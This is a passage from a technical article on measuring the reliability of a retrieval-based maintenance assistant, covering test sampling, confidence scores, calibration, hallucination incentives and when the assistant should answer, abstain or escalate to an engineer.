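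Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates the risk, which is right for individual prompts but not for the average over many prompts. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has an 86% chance of getting through three runs without a failure. But a few such prompts will fail once in three runs and appear to have a failure rate of 33%, which offsets those that appear to have none.

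Asking 3,000 different questions once gives a better estimate of the assistant's overall failure rate than asking 300 questions ten times, because runs of the same question form a cluster. If outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, and the 3,000 answers from the repeated runs give only about as much information as 370 independent ones. Repeated runs are best kept for debugging and for the few questions where an occasional wrong answer could injure somebody.

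Rewording calls for similar judgement. Suppose 70% of technicians include the part number in their question and the assistant fails 1% of the time, while the rest leave it out and it fails 6% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.5%, but a tester who always types the part number will measure 1%. If the engineer instead takes questions word for word from the log, the sample already contains the technicians' phrasings in the right proportions. Zhao points out that the engineer should not then add an allowance for rewording, since that would count the same risk twice.

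Repeated tests also help in comparing two versions of a model. In a retest for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Claude Opus 5 solved 28 of 30 sound problems and Opus 4.8 solved 24, the same gap as in the first round. The comparison depends only on the eight problems that one version solved and the other did not, and Opus 5 solved six of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. An organisation should not replace its model because of such a result, even if it appears twice, when both rounds used the same 30 problems.

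### Failures too rare to measure

The rule of three limits the reliability that testing can demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

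Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). As an alternative, they considered building several versions of a program, showing that each is moderately reliable, and multiplying their failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently, and they argued that establishing this by experiment would take as long as testing the whole system.

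In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that an observer who knows almost nothing about a system except that it has run for a long time without failing should give it roughly an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By this reasoning, an assistant that passes 3,000 tests without a serious failure has about a 50% chance of answering the next 3,000 questions without one, and technicians ask that many in three days. To justify much more confidence, an assessor needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the design, and a separate argument for how much weight that evidence deserves.

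The maintenance assistant does not need failure rates as low as aviation's, but testing still cannot show that its most serious failures are rare enough. To show that no more than one answer in a million could injure someone, the organisation would need about three million questions without such an answer. That is more than eight years of use, by which time the organisation would have replaced the model several times. Marking the answers at five minutes each would take around 140 working years.

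The engineer can shorten the test by testing only the dangerous questions. Suppose only questions about pressurised systems, 2% of the total, can lead to an injury. One failure in a million questions overall then corresponds to one in 20,000 of these, and about 60,000 tests would be enough. But this relies on the hazard analysis having found every kind of dangerous question, and testing only the 2% can't reveal any that it missed in the other 98%.

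Automatic marking can also make very large tests practical, such as comparing a million torque values with a reference table. However, if the organisation made the reference table from the same scan that the assistant uses, and the scan turned 45 newton metres into 54, the program would mark the wrong answer as correct every time. Running more tests would not reveal the error, but a person could find it quickly by checking the printed manual.

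## Estimating confidence in a single answer

On average, 3% of the maintenance assistant's answers fail. A technician who is told to tighten the P-40's mounting bolts to 45 newton metres can't tell from this average whether to start work or open the manual first. Checking all of the day's 1,000 answers would catch the 30 failures, but then the assistant would save no time. The technician needs a score for each answer that is lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

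### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is *calibrated* if its values match how often the answers are right. Of the answers that score 0.8, for example, 80% should be right. To measure this, an engineer marks *N* answers, sorts them into bins by score (usually ten), and compares each bin's average score *cₖ* with its share of right answers *aₖ*. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *nₖ* in each bin:

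ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

A score *discriminates* if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Perfect separation gives 1, and a coin toss gives 0.5. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between each score *cᵢ* and the outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

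Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

If software attached a score of 0.97 to every answer the assistant gives, and 97% of the answers were right, the score would be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² = 0.029, which looks excellent. But because every answer would have the same score, the AUROC would be 0.5 and the technician couldn't use the score to tell which answers are wrong. The table compares this score with two others.

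| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for every answer | 0 | 0.029 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 for right answers, 0.55 for wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.164 | 1.00 |
| The success rate for that kind of question (0.99, 0.98, 0.94 or 0.80) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.77 |

The score in the second row has by far the worst Brier score, but it identifies every wrong answer. An engineer who has marked some answers as right or wrong can recalibrate it by changing 0.60 to 1 and 0.55 to 0. Relabelling can't repair the constant score, because it gives every answer the same value. An engineer choosing a method should therefore compare discrimination first and correct the calibration afterwards.

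The third row uses only the failure rates from the operational profile. A technician who checked the answer to every comparison and every unanswerable question would check 200 answers a day and find 19 of the 30 failures. But nobody can tell from the question alone that the corpus has no answer. If the unanswerable questions look like the other three kinds, in the same proportions, the AUROC drops to 0.63, which a confidence method has to beat to be worth using.

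Calibration and discrimination also do not always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated than older ones, but on the GAIA benchmark they discriminated no better.

Discrimination is hard to measure when a system makes few errors. A test of 500 answers from the assistant would contain only about 15 wrong ones, so a measured AUROC of 0.80 could easily be off by 0.1 by chance.

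### Token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which can serve as a confidence score. Computing this score takes no extra calls to the model but requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that this score is biased by length and confuses wording with meaning. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer scores 0.60 and a forty-token answer 0.13. Taking the geometric mean removes the length penalty but can hide doubt about an important token. In a forty-token answer where 39 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the first digit of the torque has 0.50, the mean is 0.97. A model might also split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, giving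 "45 newton metres" 0.5 and "45 N·m" 0.4. Each answer looks doubtful, although the total probability for that torque is 0.9.

Despite these faults, the method can do well on short answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods, mostly on small models. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy, which takes much more computation and is described below. Its AUROC was only 0.68 with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and 0.61 with Qwen3-4B on school arithmetic problems. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tokens by meaning, which did better than plain probability for all six small models tested on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

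### Asking the model

An engineer can also prompt the model to give a probability that its answer is right. This takes one call and works with any model. But the number may reflect habits of phrasing that the model picked up in training, and it can change with the wording of the prompt.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's visible output, on four models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Newer models have since overtaken these. On three sets of open questions, a single stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.72 and a mean ECE of 0.23. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B was right 26% of the time and had an ECE of 0.64, which fits a typical stated confidence of around 90%.

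One way to reduce this is to prompt the model for several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 1. For the pump, the model might give 0.70 to 45 newton metres, 0.20 to 54 and 0.10 to neither. With this prompt, Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.64 to 0.20. Translating phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers worked less well, with a mean AUROC of 0.70.

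In a variant called P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. This requires a second call to the model and access to token probabilities. In the TriviaQA test with Qwen3-4B, P(True) had the highest AUROC of all the methods, 0.86, but an ECE of 0.53. It ranked the answers well, but its scores were too poorly calibrated to be read as probabilities, so an engineer would have to recalibrate them before showing them to a technician.

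### Agreement across samples and semantic entropy

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. The software can send the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how well the answers agree. This works with any model, but five answers cost about five times as much as one.

The software also has to decide which answers agree. As with marking, exact matching is too strict for this and comparing embeddings is too loose. Many methods therefore use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies one statement as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In Wang and Zhang's tests, methods that used NLI generally discriminated better than those that used embeddings.

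*Semantic entropy*, which dates from 2023, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. The software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each follows from the other. If *pₖ* is the share of samples in cluster *k*, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose seven of ten samples give 45 newton metres, two give 54, and one states that the manual has no value. Then

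H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The result is 0 if all ten samples agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Comparing ten samples in pairs, in both directions, takes up to 90 NLI judgements, but these need little compute compared with generating the samples.

The entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary, so it is 0.80 whether the assistant displays 45 or 54. To score the displayed answer, an engineer can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.7 for 45 and 0.2 for 54. Neither share is a calibrated probability until someone has compared it with marked answers.

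The table gives averages from Wang and Zhang's tests over the four models and three sets of open questions.

| Method | Answers generated per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Agreement of the answer with other samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 6 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
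| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Stated confidence under cautious and confident prompts (SteerConf) | Several | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Semantic entropy was once the leading method, but in this comparison a single well-designed prompt did slightly better with a fraction of the computation. Combining stated confidence with sampling gave the best results. Methods that had several agents debate an answer were generally weaker, partly because agents in the minority could switch to the majority's wrong answer. Even with an AUROC of 0.83, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen right one about one time in six.

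The methods would probably do worse for the maintenance assistant than these averages suggest, because the models in the study got about 30% of the questions wrong. A closer match to the assistant is GPT-5-mini on CoQA, a set of conversational questions that it answered correctly about 95% of the time. Its single stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but had an AUROC of only 0.68. Averaging over five samples raised the AUROC to 0.73 but worsened the ECE to 0.11. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray samples lowered the confidence in answers that were nearly always right.

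### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling can only reveal an error if the model doesn't make it every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They took the model's most likely answer to each question and 15 random samples, and called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested how well each method separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from an equal number of other errors. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets.

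| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that were not self-consistent. It was useless on self-consistent errors, because the entropy is zero when every sample agrees, and a right answer can at best tie with a wrong one that scores zero. An AUROC of 0.36 means that the wrong answers usually looked more trustworthy than the right ones.

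Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but fewer errors of other kinds. If this continues, sampling will detect a shrinking share of the errors that remain. The study covered 2024 models with up to 72 billion parameters, so it is only weak evidence about current models.

Retrieval can also make a model repeat the same answer. If the retriever returns revision C of the pump manual, every sample will be based on the same page and give 54 newton metres, so entropy will be zero and agreement will be 100%. Searching again with a reworded question may help if the first search missed the right page, but not if revision C is the only version in the index.

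### Probes and trained verifiers

A *probe* is a small network that uses a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, to predict whether an answer is right. To train one, an engineer records the activations at the last token of each answer, marks the answers as right or wrong, and trains the network to predict the mark from the activations. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer. It requires access to the model's internals, so in practice it works only with models the organisation runs itself.

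Of the methods in the table, the probes detected self-consistent errors best, but their AUROC was still lower than on other errors. Tan and colleagues found that models rarely share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed the first model's answer through a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

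In one set of tests, the first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a model from a different family with only 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.879. But the second model is given the same documents as the first, so it offers little protection when the manual is out of date.

A *trained verifier* is a separate program that estimates whether an answer is right without access to the internals of the model that wrote it. Wang and Zhang describe one called APRICOT, which uses only the question and the generated text. Its developers group similar questions, measure how often the target model is right in each group, and train the verifier to predict that rate. It works with any model and takes one extra pass per answer. However, a verifier that isn't given the source cannot distinguish between two similar questions when only one has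 a misleading source.

Probes and verifiers learn from marked answers, and enough of those answers must be wrong. If the assistant fails on 3% of questions, the engineer would have to mark 10,000 answers to collect 300 failures, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each. Choosing difficult questions would produce failures faster, but a verifier trained on these failures may not recognise the ones that technicians encounter.

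### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to state better numbers. One way is to penalise it by the Brier score of each answer. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the stated confidence *c* is 2(c − p), so the penalty is lowest when *c* equals *p*, the true chance that the answer is correct. A model that always claims to be 95% sure would do worse than one that reports the true chance. This training requires access to the model's weights, or a provider that offers the training. Afterwards, stating a confidence takes no more compute than it would in a model without this training.

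Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NOVA* that most such work has used questions without retrieval. They trained models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges how useful each retrieved passage is, then judges the passages as a group, and then gives an answer and a confidence. They report that ECE improved by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. The gain is modest, since models without this training had an average ECE above 0.4.

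The training rules would also need to change for a workshop. When a passage supports a wrong answer, or no passage helps, Liu and colleagues want the model to fall back on what it learned in training. This may suit trivia questions, but the maintenance assistant has to take its values from the revision in force, so in these cases it should lower its confidence and decline to answer.

### Whether the passages are enough

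The assistant fails on a fifth of the questions that have no answer in the corpus, so it would help to know whether the retrieved passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as *sufficient* if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages don't qualify. For example, the instruction "Tighten the mounting bolts to 45 newton metres" is insufficient if nothing shows which pump it applies to.

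A context can be sufficient without pointing to one answer. If the manual gives 54 newton metres for older P-40 pumps and 45 for newer ones, it meets the definition even when the technician hasn't said which pump is on the bench, because it contains the answer for both.

Another model can judge whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question, without seeing a reference answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. If it were as accurate on the assistant's questions, and the retriever always found the right page, it would flag about 46 of the day's 50 unanswerable questions, but also about 66 of the 950 answerable ones.

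Sufficiency therefore works better as one input to a score than as a rule for declining to answer. Such a rule would also block some correct answers, since models in tests by Joren and colleagues correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, some from memory and some by a lucky guess. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised Gemma 27B's accuracy by more than 10% on the HotpotQA questions it answered in the most selective settings. It made no difference on MuSiQue, where Gemma 27B got most questions wrong anyway.

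### How passages distort confidence

Giving a model retrieved passages makes it more likely to answer, which is partly the purpose of retrieval. In one of Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without retrieval and 52% with it. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave wrong answers in many cases instead of declining.

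Liu and colleagues gave two small open models only the passage with the correct answer, then added two unhelpful passages and measured how the models' stated confidence changed. Passages unrelated to the question raised average confidence and reduced AUROC by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other. Passages that were on topic but didn't answer the question also raised confidence. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about a third.

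Passing more chunks to the model, one of the repairs described earlier, also brings in more irrelevant text. An engineer who makes that change should measure calibration again, because answers scored 0.9 may no longer be correct as often as before.

Good evidence can have the opposite effect. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether models could assign the right level of confidence to scientific claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level 48.7% of the time on its own and 89.3% of the time with an online search. The task concerns how well established a claim is, rather than how likely the model's own answer is to be right. Still, the result suggests that the content of the extra passages, rather than retrieval itself, made the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment overconfident.

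### Faithful answers from false documents

Joren and colleagues' definition allows a context to be sufficient but wrong. For example, a sufficiency check would pass Revision C because it gives a clear torque for the right pump.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this with three small models. It paired each question with one set of passages that lacked the answer and another in which the correct name or number in a passage was replaced with a wrong one. The prompt told the models to decline if the passages did not contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was false. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the correct answer in only 3%. Asking them to reason about the evidence first made little difference.

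One check compares the answer with the one the model gives without any passages, and rejects it if the two conflict. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also rejected many correct answers. For the P-40, the check would probably accept 54 newton metres, because it doesn't use the model's answer from memory when the model's confidence in that answer is low, as is likely for a single pump's torque.

In this case, every method described so far is likely to give the wrong answer a high score. The tokens are probable because the model is copying them from the page. The samples agree, the passage is sufficient to answer the question, and a second model reading the same page would give the same answer. Larger models may be better at spotting an implausible name in a trivia question, but both 45 and 54 are plausible torques. The document office's records would reveal the error, because they show that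 revision D has replaced revision C.

### Confidence that an answer is true, or only grounded

The pump example gives all four combinations of grounded and true:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 45 newton metres, from revision D | 54 newton metres, from revision C |
| Not grounded | 45 newton metres, from the model's memory, with a citation to a page that doesn't give it | 54 newton metres, invented |

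If the assistant may give only answers that its sources support, the chance that it gives an acceptable one is

P(grounded and true) = P(grounded) × P(true | grounded)

If an answer has a 98% chance of being grounded in its sources, and a grounded answer has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that the answer is acceptable (both grounded and true) is about 97%. If someone uploads new manuals for one aircraft type without withdrawing the old revisions, the chance that a grounded answer about that type is true might fall to 90%. The chance of an acceptable answer about that type would then drop to 88%, but a score that only compares answers with their sources would stay at 98%.

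The two factors need different evidence. Software can estimate grounding by checking each claim in the answer against its source passage. Whether the source is right depends on its revision status, its scope and how the organisation approved it. The assistant should therefore not present a grounding score as the chance that an answer is correct. The technician would learn more from "Page 212, revision D, in force" than from "98% confident", provided the software takes the status from the document office's records.

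### Confidence in each claim

A torque value is a single claim, but a procedure may contain a dozen. If each of 12 claims has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole answer has an 89% chance of being entirely right. If errors tend to occur together, the chance is higher, up to 99%. Unsupported claims clustered in the audit of Google's AI Overviews, so multiplying the scores of separate claims may underestimate the chance that the whole answer is right.

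A single score for the procedure doesn't show the technician where to look. A score of 0.89 could mean slight doubt about every step or serious doubt about one. Software can score each claim separately by splitting the answer into claims and counting how many other samples support each one. Checking 12 claims against five samples takes 60 comparisons, in addition to the computation needed to generate the samples. Using token probabilities, where they are available, takes less computation because the software can examine only the tokens that make up a number or a part name.

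The software can then weight the claims by severity. Doubt about the colour of a sealant matters less than doubt about the pressure at which a fitting is safe to open, and an average over 12 claims could hide the more dangerous doubt.

Scoring an answer's claims cannot reveal what the answer leaves out. If a procedure omits the warning to release hydraulic pressure, each of the remaining claims may be true, grounded and present in every sample. The scores would then all be high, even though the omission is one of the assistant's most dangerous failures. To catch it, the software has to check that each warning in the source appears in the answer.

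### New topics

Calibration depends on the questions as well as the score. The constant score of 0.97 is perfectly calibrated for the assistant's usual mix, but not for any single kind of question. It is 2 points too low for look-ups and 17 points too high for questions without an answer. It is also too high overall in the workshop with more comparisons and unanswerable questions, where the failure rate is 5.1%. An engineer should check calibration separately for each kind of question, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

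A change of subject can also weaken discrimination, which is harder to repair. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 on other errors. The best method can also vary between sets of questions. In Wang and Zhang's study, for instance, SteerConf discriminated best on HotpotQA, but another method did best on CoQA. A published ranking can suggest which methods to try, but the organisation has to test them on its own questions to choose between them.

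If the organisation adds manuals for a new type of aircraft, it should mark a sample of answers about that aircraft before showing technicians any confidence figures for it. Marking 100 answers takes about a working day. If answers that score 0.97 are really right only 90% of the time, the sample will contain about ten wrong answers instead of three, which is usually enough to notice. A drop to 95% would be much harder to detect. With so few wrong answers, the sample would also give little evidence of whether wrong answers still tend to score lower than right ones.

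## Deciding when to answer, abstain or escalate

An answer with a well-calibrated score of 0.93 has a 7% chance of being wrong. The assistant can show the answer, abstain and leave the technician to search the manual, or escalate, which means abstaining and passing the question to an engineer. The best choice depends on both the score and how bad each possible outcome would be.

### A threshold from costs

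Suppose an escalated question costs 10 units, mostly in the engineer's time, and a wrong answer costs 200. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, showing it costs (1 − p) × 200 on average, which is less than 10 only when *p* is above 0.95. In general, the assistant should answer when

p > 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of a wrong answer)

The cost of escalating should include engineers' mistakes. If engineers got 2% of escalated questions wrong, escalating would cost 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 14, and the threshold would fall to 93%.

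One threshold rarely suits every question. If a wrong paint code costs 20 to put right, the threshold is only 50% confidence. If a missing pressure-release step costs 100,000, the threshold rises to 99.99%. No organisation could mark enough answers to show that a score of 0.9999 is accurate, which is another reason to open the approved page for such questions without using the model.

Abstaining without escalating makes sense when the technician can find the answer quickly. If the retriever has found the right page but the score is low because the scan is smudged, the assistant can show the page. If no page seems to have the answer, asking an engineer will probably waste less time than sending the technician to look for a page that does.

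### Why models guess

A software threshold acts only on what the model has written, and models often write an answer when they should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace this tendency to how developers train and grade models. They first made the argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

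The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Any such model can also classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Some facts, such as a person's birthday or the torque for one particular pump, follow no pattern, so the classifier cannot learn them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

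Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the second part of the argument is that grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

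They illustrate the effect with two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the models' scores after penalties for wrong answers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
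| Score with a penalty of 19 | −379 | −1,439 |

The usual score puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for declining. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the preprint mistakenly lists 2), and 0.95 gives 19. The maintenance costs lead to the same figure. Compared with escalating, a right answer saves 10 units and a wrong one loses 190, or 19 times as much.

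The grader should also state the penalty in the question so the model can adjust to it. When the instructions stated there was no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%). It had scored lower on the usual test because it declined to answer more often.

In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Under the usual grading, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted a high score would have left the safeguard out. With stated penalties, it improved the scores of all four models. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining, which also helped.

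The models generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always declined would have scored higher. An engineer therefore can't rely on a prompt that tells the assistant to answer only when it is 95% sure.

### Objections to the argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that hallucinations are inevitable in transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all LLMs. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact, so better incentives can change its style but not the cause of hallucinations. They argue that only an external check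 can stop false answers, and report that a program that compares claims with a structured database stopped false answers in their tests.

The strong version of this objection does not fit the evidence. Models decline more often when the stakes rise, and their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. But better incentives would not stop the assistant from giving the torque value from revision C, since nothing on the page shows that it is out of date. For that error, Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that the system needs an external check.

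Other researchers question how much new benchmarks would change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing makes the most sense on multiple-choice tests, where even a random choice can earn points. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, and a new scoring rule for benchmarks would not remove that pressure.

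Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Their scoring gives no credit for a hedged answer such as "probably 45, but check the revision", even though that might be the most useful reply in a workshop.

### What developers and benchmarks have done since

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54 out of 100.

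The benchmark also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash on the earlier version. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on the new version is 4%. The questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that developers can now train models to decline, though they do not always do so. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 68%, but a net score of 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right.

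Several teams have trained models with rewards for declining to answer or penalties for confident errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for declining could cut wrong answers substantially without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models for RAG, penalizes errors more heavily when the model was highly confident. This reduced the average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

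Most such training fixes one trade-off between answering and declining, so it can't suit both questions about paint codes and questions about torques. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. In an earlier attempt, the model didn't behave differently at different thresholds.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied the scoring idea to three commercial RAG products. They loaded 1,000 documents into each and asked 1,000 questions, three times over. For 18 questions, which they call canaries, the documents did not contain the answer. They counted any answer to a canary as wrong, even a true one, because the product could not have found it in the documents.

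| Product | Right | Declined | Right when it answered | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

Gemini's product had the highest accuracy, but it answered almost every canary. About 60% of those answers were true, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. It would seldom have learned the contents of a private maintenance manual. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty from 1 to 9. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, and its product came last of the three at their main penalty of 4, so the ranking does not favor their employer. With only 18 canaries, the difference between 16.7% and 22.2% is a single canary, which is too small to mean much.

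### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers itself. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports coverage with the error rate, because an assistant can improve either one by worsening the other. The table shows this trade-off for a day with 1,000 questions and 30 wrong answers, when the assistant escalates its lowest-scoring answers. The 150 lowest-scoring answers include 20 of the errors. All rows are invented. The table uses the costs of 10 and 200 given above and assumes that engineers make no mistakes.

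| Escalated | Errors among them | Wrong answers left | Error rate of answers shown | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 3.0% | 6,000 |
| 50 | 11 | 19 | 2.0% | 4,300 |
| 150 | 20 | 10 | 1.2% | 3,500 |
| 300 | 25 | 5 | 0.7% | 4,000 |
| 500 | 28 | 2 | 0.4% | 5,400 |

If the assistant escalated 150 questions at random, those questions would include 4.5 errors on average. The other 850 answers would still have an error rate of 3.0%, and the total cost would rise to 6,600, so escalating without a useful score is worse than not escalating at all.

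The lowest-cost row, with 150 escalations, is consistent with the 95% threshold. Increasing escalations from 50 to 150 catches nine errors in the 100 additional questions, which is worthwhile because more than 5% of those answers are wrong. Increasing them from 150 to 300 catches only five errors in 150 questions, or 3.3%. The score in this example has an AUROC of about 0.84, close to the best methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison, but a third of the errors are still among the answers shown.

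### Conformal risk control

The 95% rule works only if answers scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time. *Conformal* methods instead set a threshold directly from marked examples, and their guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. Leung and colleagues list conformal abstention among the remedies for a model that answers when it should decline.

Suppose the organisation wants no more than 2% of questions to get a wrong answer from the assistant. With conformal risk control, the engineer takes these steps:

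1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from those technicians ask, leaving out any that helped to train the score. Run the assistant on them, mark the answers and record the scores.
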